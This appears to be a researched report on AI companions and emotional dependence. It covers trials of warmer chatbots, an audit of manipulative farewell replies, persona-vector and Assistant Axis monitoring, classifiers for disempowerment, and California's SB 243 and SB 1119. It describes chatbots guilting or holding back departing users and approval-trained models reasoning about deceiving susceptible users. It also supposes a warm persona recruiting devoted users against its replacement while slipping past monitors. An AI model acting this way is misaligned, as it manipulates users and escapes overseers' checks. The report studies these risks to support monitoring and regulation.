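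The researchers also looked for participants who liked the AI less over time but grew sadder about each week's end, a pattern they associate with dependency. About 23% fitted it. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warmer model rather than a colder one, and for every 11 when the warmer model also discussed emotional topics. This is far from a diagnosis, because the classification is based only on whether each person's ratings went up or down. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

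The warmer models brought users little benefit. Straight after a conversation, they lifted mood by 2.5 points more than the colder models, but this advantage shrank over the month. Emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and social health (loneliness and social connection) did not detectably differ between users of warmer and colder models. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations displaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

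### What produced the attachment

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting of about +0.5 and fell when the model was warmer than that. This resembles the reaction to GPT-4o in April 2025, when obvious flattery put many people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak.

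The steering vector changed several of the model's behaviors at once. In a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Participants may have become attached partly because the model agreed with them, but the trial cannot separate the effect of that agreement from the effects of the model's warmth or its claims about its own life.

Participants easily noticed whether the AI remembered them, but memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the model, and mostly small or undetectable effects on other measures. Four weeks of short chats may not show what years of shared history would do. The topic of conversation had a larger effect, at least on reliance. Discussing emotional subjects raised it by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of the model's manner.

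A trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also suggests that both the product and the user affect emotional dependence. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), the main result was that the type of conversation and the choice between text and different voices influenced dependence. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. GPT-4o was not instructed to provide emotional support in this trial, but *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that people's preferences changed substantially after 28 days of five-minute conversations about personal or open-ended topics.

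The result of Kirk's trial most relevant to devotion may be a change in belief. Participants with warmer models became 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, an effect that did not appear after a single session. Some of the users who posted manifestos for their chatbots in 2025 seem to have believed they were helping a being in distress. But a small average shift in belief does not show that people would act on it, and apart from the few minutes participants spent saying goodbye, the published results do not measure sacrifice for the AI. Participants also discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the researchers are reporting that task separately.

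Volunteers who earn £12 an hour to talk to an assigned model also differ from people who seek out a companion. They may be less likely to become attached, but the payment keeps some of them talking long after they would otherwise have stopped.

### When users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) audited six companion apps and found that five manipulated users who tried to leave. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list, and two people classified the app's reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

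The five manipulative apps used such tactics in 37.4% of replies on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made users feel that they were leaving too soon, while others hinted at something they would miss or described physically holding them back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used none of these tactics.

These percentages cover only replies to a goodbye, and many people close the app without saying one. In three other sets of conversations, users said goodbye 11.5% to 23.2% of the time. If the same rates applied to the five apps, users would receive a manipulative farewell in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. People in long conversations were more likely to say goodbye, so the heaviest users would probably see more of these messages.

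To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, though the neutral one differed slightly from the first experiment's. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

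| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

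Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral farewell did. The study's headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. The most effective reply increased the time about sixfold, but this added less than a minute and a half of conversation.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages after the other replies, so staying longer did not mean that people were enjoying themselves. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes as after 15. These results show that a chatbot can delay the departure of people who have barely interacted with it and are not attached to it.

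Every reply except the hint and the protest that it was too soon to leave significantly increased people's intention to quit the app. The hint kept people more than twice as long as the protest, so a company that tested these replies for engagement and complaints would probably choose the hint, as would a system acting to avoid attention.

Pleading was the least effective of the five manipulative replies, and guilt did not explain any of the extra time. This is only weak evidence against De Freitas's later theory that a companion's simulated distress holds people by making them want to care for it, because few people would feel responsible for a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. Interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) suggest that such pleas may work differently in a long relationship. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him. When another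 user complained that he was tired of studying, his companion turned the conversation to its own needs. Users sometimes found this unnatural but comforted the companion anyway. The interviews cannot show how common such pleas are or whether they create the attachment. Testing whether they do would take a longer version of the farewell experiment.

### Whose goal the models served

These results can all be explained without assuming that a chatbot wanted to keep its users. In the experiments, people supplied the aim. Williams and colleagues rewarded models for winning approval, Kirk and colleagues added the warmth, and De Freitas and colleagues chose Jessie's replies, taking the manipulative ones from real apps. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' replies came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of adjusting the model. Some apps in the audit also offer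 characters created by users, who may have wanted them to be possessive.

The models trained on approval provide the closest thing to evidence of a plan. Williams and colleagues let one of them reason in private before answering. Its reasoning often discussed manipulating or deceiving susceptible users, nearly always with the justification that this was for their own good, and only rarely with an openly harmful motive. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect what determines the reply. It would also be easy to misread, because a monitor searching for malice would mostly find stated concern for the user.

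The same design could test whether the chatbot has an aim of its own, because the simulated users' profiles already include an occupation. One susceptible user, for example, is an IT manager who is struggling to give up smoking. Researchers could vary the users' jobs while keeping their feedback the same, and tell the chatbot that its developer was about to replace it. If it then worked harder to win over the IT manager than an equally susceptible florist, a drive for approval would not explain the difference. The chatbot might still be imitating science fiction, so researchers would also need to check whether the behavior persisted when they changed the scenario.

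## Monitoring a model's persona and its users' conversations

A test like that uses simulated users, so it can be run before a model is released. After release, the developer can monitor the model's internal activations, which might show its persona changing, and its conversations, which might show users becoming attached.

### How a trait becomes a direction

A persona vector is the same kind of direction as the steering vector in the British trials, but here it is mainly used for measurement. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced the method in the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*.

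Finding a persona vector begins with a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the rest can be automatic. The model answers a set of questions under instructions that encourage flattery and again under instructions that discourage it. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, which helps confirm that the two groups differ. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups.

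To score a new reply, researchers average its activations and measure how far the result lies along the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to economic games, gives the score as a dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the flattering answers average (5, 5) and the frank ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to a length of 1. Projected onto this direction, the flattering answers score 7 on average and the frank ones 2. A new reply with activations of (4, 3) scores 5, so it is closer to the flattering answers than to the frank ones.

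A developer can also score training data before using it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports that the vectors in the original work predicted how further training would change a model's traits and flagged data likely to cause unwanted changes. In the example, a batch of training answers that averaged 6 would be suspicious if the model's own answers to the same prompts averaged 3. The developer could remove the highest-scoring answers or look at them more closely.

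Monitoring a model's internals may not give an earlier warning than reading its replies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a later monitor that almost perfectly separated harmful training from harmless training, even on kinds of data it had not seen, but detected significant drift at about the same point in training at which the model's replies became measurably worse. The paper also notes the lack of a reported null test for any of the internal methods it covers. Such a test would show how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

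### Drift from the default persona

A trait vector can only detect a trait that someone chose in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far a model had moved from its usual helpful persona, regardless of what it was becoming. Several of them work at Anthropic, but they studied three models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

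The researchers instructed each of three models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and collected 1,200 answers for each one. They then averaged the activations for each character the model had played convincingly. In all three models, the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation in its default persona minus its average when fully in character. A high score on this axis means the model is behaving as it usually does.

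To see when a model's persona drifts, researchers had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. The tested models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that caused the most drift included emotional confessions and demands to describe what being an AI feels like.

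The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on a gradual drift over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its normal range after it had taken on the role of a criminal information broker. A user who confides in a chatbot every night keeps sending the kind of message that lowers its score and seldom asks practical questions that would raise it again.

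When the researchers pushed models far from the assistant end of the axis, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. This style resembles that of the Spiral Personas Lopez described, which supports the view that a seed prompt triggers a tendency the model already has. But the three models they tested did not include GPT-4o, which was behind most of those personas.

A model's distance from its default persona correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), so it is a rough guide to danger. A model playing an angel was about as far from the default persona as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

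### What limiting the activations achieved

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep Qwen and Llama near their default persona, using a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum score on the axis and, only when the model's score falls below that minimum, adds just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back up. With a minimum of 10, for example, a score of 6 would become 10 and a score of 12 would stay the same. The minimum that worked best was close to the default persona's average score, so capping probably makes small adjustments to many ordinary replies too.

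They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model break its rules, in this case by giving it a harmful character to play. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of 26% to 35%.

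Two of their case studies are closer to emotional overreliance. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a trauma and then said they would never talk to anyone else. Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". In the other, Llama told an increasingly attached user that it had never met anyone like them, and later endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed both conversations with capping, both models remained supportive but encouraged contact with other people, and Llama treated the user's suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

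These replays are encouraging, but they reused the user's original messages word for word. A real user might have argued with the more reserved replies or left for another app.

Lu and colleagues do not report using either tool in a deployed product. They suggest the axis as a real-time measure for future deployments and call using capping in production an open challenge. They did not test it on frontier models or on models that reason at length before answering.

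Outsiders cannot make these measurements on a closed model because they have no access to its activations. As a substitute, *Nautilus Compass* compares prompts with reference examples, which users can write themselves. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures persona drift from a model's outputs in long coding sessions, although Lu and colleagues found little drift when the subject was coding.

### Reading 1.5 million conversations

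The other way to monitor attachment is to read what people and models write. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

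The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses language models to summarize conversations without identifying details. A small Claude model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each type of risk, from none to severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: attachment, dependence on the AI to function, vulnerability, and treating the AI as an authority.

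More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a severe case rated as moderate would still count as agreement.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for people who use Claude mainly as a confidant.

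Evidence that harm had already happened was even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and sometimes to have acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures minimums, since many people would never come back to tell Claude what went wrong.

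### Attachment, deference and approval

Users' attachment to the AI and deference to its authority were the conditions most strongly associated with signs of actual harm. This doesn't show that they caused the harm, since a crisis might lead someone to become attached to the AI, defer to it and make poor decisions.

In the study's summaries of severe attachment, users gave the AI a name and an anniversary date, and wrote "memory files" to preserve its identity between conversations. In more than half the cases in one cluster, they said the relationship was real and not role-play. Attached users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist, and often as a romantic partner. Most were attached to the AI as they found it rather than to a character they had created.

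Deferential users usually treated the AI as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The classifier also flagged users who required the AI to call *them* "Master", wrongly labeling domineering users as submissive.

To learn how users felt about risky conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval fell below average only when users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgments, often with regret.

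This is further evidence against using users' approval to detect harm, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Misled users may be pleased because they have not noticed that they were misled. But the comparison is between different conversations, so it cannot show that the same user would have rated a more careful reply lower.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. For each prompt, they used a preference model (a type of reward model) trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select from up to 32 answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as those picked without the model. Using such a model in training would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it.

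The study rates each conversation separately and cannot track a user from one to the next, which is an important limitation for detecting a following. Its method could identify a user who says he cannot live without the AI, but would miss one whose attachment shows only in how he has changed over six months.

### Labelling companion conversations

Nguyen and colleagues studied users of companion apps, where attachment should be easier to find. They analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding conversations that were only role-play. Annotators labelled each user message for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, and separately for harm from the relationship.

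At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance, because the two most frequent behaviours, telling the AI about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion, are not harmful by themselves. The behaviours closest to compulsion and exclusivity were much rarer. In five conversations users claimed that the AI understood or supported them as no person could, in five they said they needed other people less, and in one the user described repeatedly failing to stop using the app.

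The harm figure is also broad. One of the 12 cases was a short, bad-tempered chat in which the user rejected a chatbot's attempt at friendship. The list of harms includes dependency and attachment, which overlap with the behaviours listed as overreliance, so the definitions themselves create some of the association between overreliance and harm.

The researchers then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours. Each model saw a message with up to five messages before and after it. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met the researchers' standard for satisfactory detection. No combination found any examples of the other two, needing other people less and being unable to stop.

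The successful results are probably optimistic. The researchers tried many combinations and reported the best one for each behaviour. They also tested on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, which made the detectors easier to compare but is very different from normal use. For example, claims of exclusivity appeared in only 16 of 12,726 user messages.

If a detector caught 90% of these claims and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, about 96% of its flags in the test would be correct. On all 12,726 messages, it would find about 14 real claims and raise 127 false alarms, so nine in ten flags would be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their test scores do not show how precise the detectors would be in deployment, and they recommend responding to recurring combinations of behaviours instead of single messages.

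Recurring patterns were difficult to study with these data because half of the participants whose chats had usable timestamps had histories of no more than about two and a half hours. A detector trained or tested on such short histories has had little exposure to dependence that grows over months.

### A persona that never flatters

A warm persona that does nothing obviously wrong is harder to catch with either kind of monitoring. Suppose it tells a hospital's network administrator that his business plan is weak, admits when it is unsure and encourages him to visit his brother. It remembers his fears and always asks about them. After six months he trusts it more than anyone he knows, and when he hears that its developer plans to replace it, he wants to help it.

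| Signal | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector | Low, because the persona gives honest criticism |
| Assistant Axis | Uncertain, and affected by how emotional his messages are |
| Relationship-seeking direction from the British trials | High, as it would be for many warm companions |
| Distorted beliefs, moral judgments or actions | None or mild, at least until he acts |
| Attachment | Moderate or severe, if he expresses it |
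| Genuine companion, private life, trust in the AI's advice | Present, as in many harmless relationships |
| Exclusivity, less need of other people | Probably absent while he still sees his brother |

A more precise sycophancy vector would not help much. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that models represent agreeing with a user's mistakes and praising the user along separate directions, and that researchers could change one without changing the other. A model could therefore score low on both and still offer a lot of emotional validation.

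The Assistant Axis could miss the persona for a different reason. In Llama, the traits closest to the default assistant included "patient", "generous" and "supportive", which all describe this persona well. The persona might win the administrator's loyalty while staying within the normal range, and capping would then not affect it.

The relationship-seeking direction and the attachment label are the most likely to show a signal. But they measure how warm the model is and how attached the user says he is, not the purpose of the attachment. Neither could be used to distinguish this persona from one whose user had sought a close companion, or from one that a company had designed to keep subscribers.

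In principle, a developer could build a persona vector for recruiting users to serve the AI. This would require example replies, probably from a model instructed to act as a recruiter, and these might be much cruder than the replies of a model that really had the persona. The vector would also score one reply at a time, so it could miss a persona whose replies are each innocent on their own. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a persona may not correspond to a single direction in the model's activations, and that some of it may not show up there.

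Adding a label for devotion to conversations seems more practical. Neither study has a category for what users do on the AI's behalf, although both found hints of it. Some Claude users built systems to preserve their AI partner's identity, and one companion user felt guilty about not making enough time for their AI. The label could record offers to save, promote or protect the AI, and whether the user or the model raised the subject first. A developer could then look for unprompted requests that recurred across many users.

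Sharma and colleagues used Claude to judge conversations with Claude. This is efficient, and they checked its ratings against people's. But if a model were deliberately cultivating followers, a related model might share its aims or blind spots. A similar worry led Lopez to search for her cases by hand. Using a judge from another developer would reduce that risk, but would also mean sending intimate conversations to another company.

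### The cost to privacy

Monitoring for attachment means examining some of the most private things people write. The conversations Nguyen and colleagues studied covered infidelity, sexuality, self-harm and family conflict. The participants agreed to donate them, but the partners and relatives they described had not consented. The researchers ran their detectors on their own machines so that no outside company would receive the text, and paraphrased the quotations they published.

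Sharma and colleagues protected privacy by working from summaries and looking at single conversations. Because they did not link conversations, they could not follow an attachment as it developed. Detecting a slow change requires linking a person's conversations over months, and detecting a group of devoted followers requires comparing many people, so the most useful monitoring intrudes most on privacy.

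Internal monitoring can be less intrusive, because a developer could store a score for each reply and delete the text. A long run of low scores on the Assistant Axis might still reveal that someone talks to the chatbot about their troubles every night. A developer could reduce this risk by combining scores from many users and examining individual conversations only when an unusual pattern appears.

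Nguyen and colleagues argue that more severe responses to an alarm should require more evidence. Gently asking what the user thinks needs less evidence than restricting access or contacting someone else. A false alarm could interrupt a relationship that is helping someone, and people who know that software monitors them for signs of attachment may stop confiding in it or learn to hide those signs.

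They also warn that companies could keep these signals as lasting profiles, or use them to increase engagement. A safety team could use a list of the most attached users to decide whom to protect. A sales team could use the same list to see who is least likely to cancel, and an AI system looking for allies could use it to choose whom to approach first, if it had access.

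## California's companion chatbot law, SB 243

Developers decide for themselves whether to test for emotional reliance or monitor conversations for it. California's SB 243, by state senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker, made some other safeguards compulsory from 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as one of the first few American laws on companion chatbots and the first with protections tailored to minors. The bill originally aimed to limit manipulation and dependence as well as suicide, but legislators removed the clause that came closest to addressing dependence before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

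### Which products the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. This includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker sells it for. The law then excludes three kinds of product:

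- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game bots that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant that neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response.

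Replika is an easy case, because it offers an ongoing relationship and fits none of the exclusions.

A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, is probably covered too. It can comfort a lonely user and return to the subject the next day, and the first exclusion doesn't apply because people use it for much more than work. The definition is likely to capture some general-purpose chatbots, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's commentary on California's later chatbot statute. TechNet, a technology trade association, had objected to covering such chatbots. It asked whether a mock job interview would count as meeting a social need, and whether a model that draws on earlier queries is sustaining a relationship.

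OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover ChatGPT. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's final vote, contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions. But the same analysis cites a teenager whom ChatGPT allegedly coached towards suicide, and the enacted law's definition of a companion chatbot does not mention marketing.

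Whether the law covers a smart speaker depends on its software. A speaker that only sets timers and plays music is excluded, but one that runs a language model, remembers its owner's divorce and consoles her about it would lose the exclusion and would probably meet the main definition. Tech Oversight's *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025), a letter from an advocacy group, criticized the bill for exempting Amazon's Alexa products, but the exemption covers only devices that stay impersonal.

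### What operators have to do

An operator, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available in California, must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. An app that plainly presents itself as AI may never have to show this notice. Every operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

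The strictest duty is to maintain a protocol for preventing a companion chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. An operator without one may not let the chatbot engage with users at all. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

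An operator that knows a user is a minor has three more duties. It must disclose that the user is talking to AI. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. At least every three hours of a continuing interaction, it must also remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. Like ChatGPT's break reminders, this reminder depends on session length, so many heavy users would never see it. The Assembly analysis cites an estimate that Character.AI's users average about two hours a day.

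From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for handling suicidal ideation. They must not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data. The referral counts will be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean either that few users were suicidal or that the operator failed to detect those who were. The law's requirement to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" may help. Operators do not have to report figures on attachment or compulsive use.

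Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 is a minimum, although The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots* describes the damages as "up to $1,000 per incident". A user with $400 of provable losses from three violations could apparently claim $3,000.

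TechNet argued that this would punish operators for trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice. In *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Judiciary replied that a missing notice would not be enough without concrete harm, such as self-harm, a worsened mental health condition or a diagnosable psychological injury. The committee expects most successful claimants to have losses well above the $1,000 minimum, so the minimum may matter less than the right to recover legal fees.

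### What the bill lost

The version that the two Assembly committees considered in July 2025 was much broader than the law.

| Subject | Bill as amended on 3 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use | No provision |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For everyone, at the start and at least every three hours | For everyone only where a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors |
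| Audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | No provision |
| Annual reports | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator made crisis referrals, and what its protocols are |
| Excluded products | Customer service bots | Also some business tools, game bots and speakers |

The clause on rewards was aimed at a pattern familiar from slot machines, in which unpredictable payouts keep people playing. The paediatricians' association for California said such rewards could lead to compulsive use, especially among minors. The second half of the clause was broader, covering any encouragement of "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It applied to adults as well as children. It would very likely have covered a companion that answered a goodbye by hinting at one more thing to say, the most effective tactic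 in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment.

Legislators had read some of the research on this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) quotes a chatbot encouraging a fictional taxi driver named Pedro to take methamphetamine so that he could keep working. The quotation comes from Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. The committee also discussed GPT-4o's flattery and users who had become psychologically dependent on chatbots, but none of this material led to a duty in the final law.

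Amendments made on 4 September, a week before the final votes, removed the rewards clause. The reason is hard to establish. The Assembly's analysis of the amended bill lists the new exemptions and the cuts to notices and audits, but does not mention the clause. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, but then reprints an objection to the clause as though it were still in the bill.

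That objection, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, is the most likely explanation. The group argued that a ban on encouraging engagement restricts speech, so a court would uphold it only if it served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify controlling what adults could experience. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported in July that several legislators acknowledged their technology bills might face difficulty in federal court, and described the debate over SB 243 as typical.

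The reason for weakening the reports is better documented. The Judiciary Committee warned that requiring counts of what users and chatbots said about suicide might be unconstitutional, because a federal appeals court had recently blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. Padilla was willing to redraft the section. The enacted version has operators count their own referrals instead. This avoids much of the constitutional problem, but it means that nobody outside the companies will learn how often a chatbot brought up suicide first.

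The Assembly analysis says only that self-reporting replaced the audits, which is a little misleading because the July bill had required both. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had called the notice, reporting and audit requirements too onerous. According to The Decoder, supporters of the revised bill described it as a compromise that took technical feasibility into account.

### Who still supported it

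The case for acting quickly was strong. Megan Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argued in July that companion chatbots were designed to be addictive and deprived young people of practice handling conflict and differing views. The state's psychiatrists wanted the data on suicidal ideation.

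The September amendments lost the bill some of this support. Tech Oversight withdrew its backing over the weaker notices, the exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay in reporting until 2027. It also objected that duties triggered by actual knowledge of a child's age are easy to evade, since an operator can avoid finding out. The list of supporters shrank from eight organisations in July to three by 10 September. Common Sense Media and the paediatricians were among those no longer on it.

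Common Sense Media sponsored a rival bill, AB 1064, which covered only children. The original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), but the final version was narrower. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 but signed SB 243. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

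SB 243's mandatory suicide protocol, backed by a right to sue, could save lives, so Tech Oversight's complaint that the law had become "little more than value signaling" seems too harsh. But the group's warning about a false sense of protection is reasonable for dependence, because a parent or user might assume that a companion chatbot law deals with emotional dependence.

### The first nine months

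It is hard to tell how much SB 243 has changed. In August 2025, before the law existed, OpenAI described plans to direct users to crisis services, so such features can't simply be credited to the law. The law's first annual reports are still months away.

Lawsuits over chatbot harm have continued, but they do not depend on SB 243, which expressly leaves other remedies in place. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* mentions claims against OpenAI for wrongful death and assisted suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a San Francisco case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The law's suicide protocol is meant to prevent similar harm, but it is unclear whether he relies on SB 243. A claim under the law would require him to show that the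 operator broke one of its specific duties and that the breach injured him.

Legislators returned to the subject within days of the law taking effect. Padilla's SB 300 would have required operators to prevent sexually explicit exchanges with minors, including text, whereas SB 243 required "reasonable measures". SB 300 passed the Senate 38 to 0, but on 30 August 2026 the Assembly moved it to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). On the same day, AB 2023, a children's safety bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, went to the Senate's inactive file at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

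AB 2023 had not really failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* describes it as a companion to SB 1119, and Wicks and Padilla both authored the version that went forward. The Legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed it as Adam's Law on 10 September.

### Adam's Law

SB 1119 restores much of what was cut from SB 243, but mainly for people under 18. An operator must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly use an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. For chatbots on the web, proposed state regulations would accept methods such as facial age estimation but not a user's own statement of their age. The age requirement addresses Tech Oversight's complaint that operators could avoid knowing who was a child, but it somewhat reduces adults' privacy.

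The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to switch off memory of past conversations and push notifications by default, with some flexibility on memory for those aged 16 and 17. A child may spend at most an hour in one session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots unless a linked parent changes the limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of 14 things to a child. Several concern attachment:

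- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- using excessive praise or flattery;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions;
- expressing romantic interest;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often.

The requirement for independent audits also returns. The first audit is due by the start of 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over violations of most of the protections, but emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious distress.

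SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so they should end when the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacements begin on 1 July. Between those dates, neither law appears to require break reminders for children, though the suicide protocol would still apply.

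### A devoted adult

Suppose the hospital network administrator from the monitoring example talks every night to a persona on a general-purpose assistant. He knows the persona is AI, he isn't suicidal, and he would break his employer's rules to keep it from being replaced.

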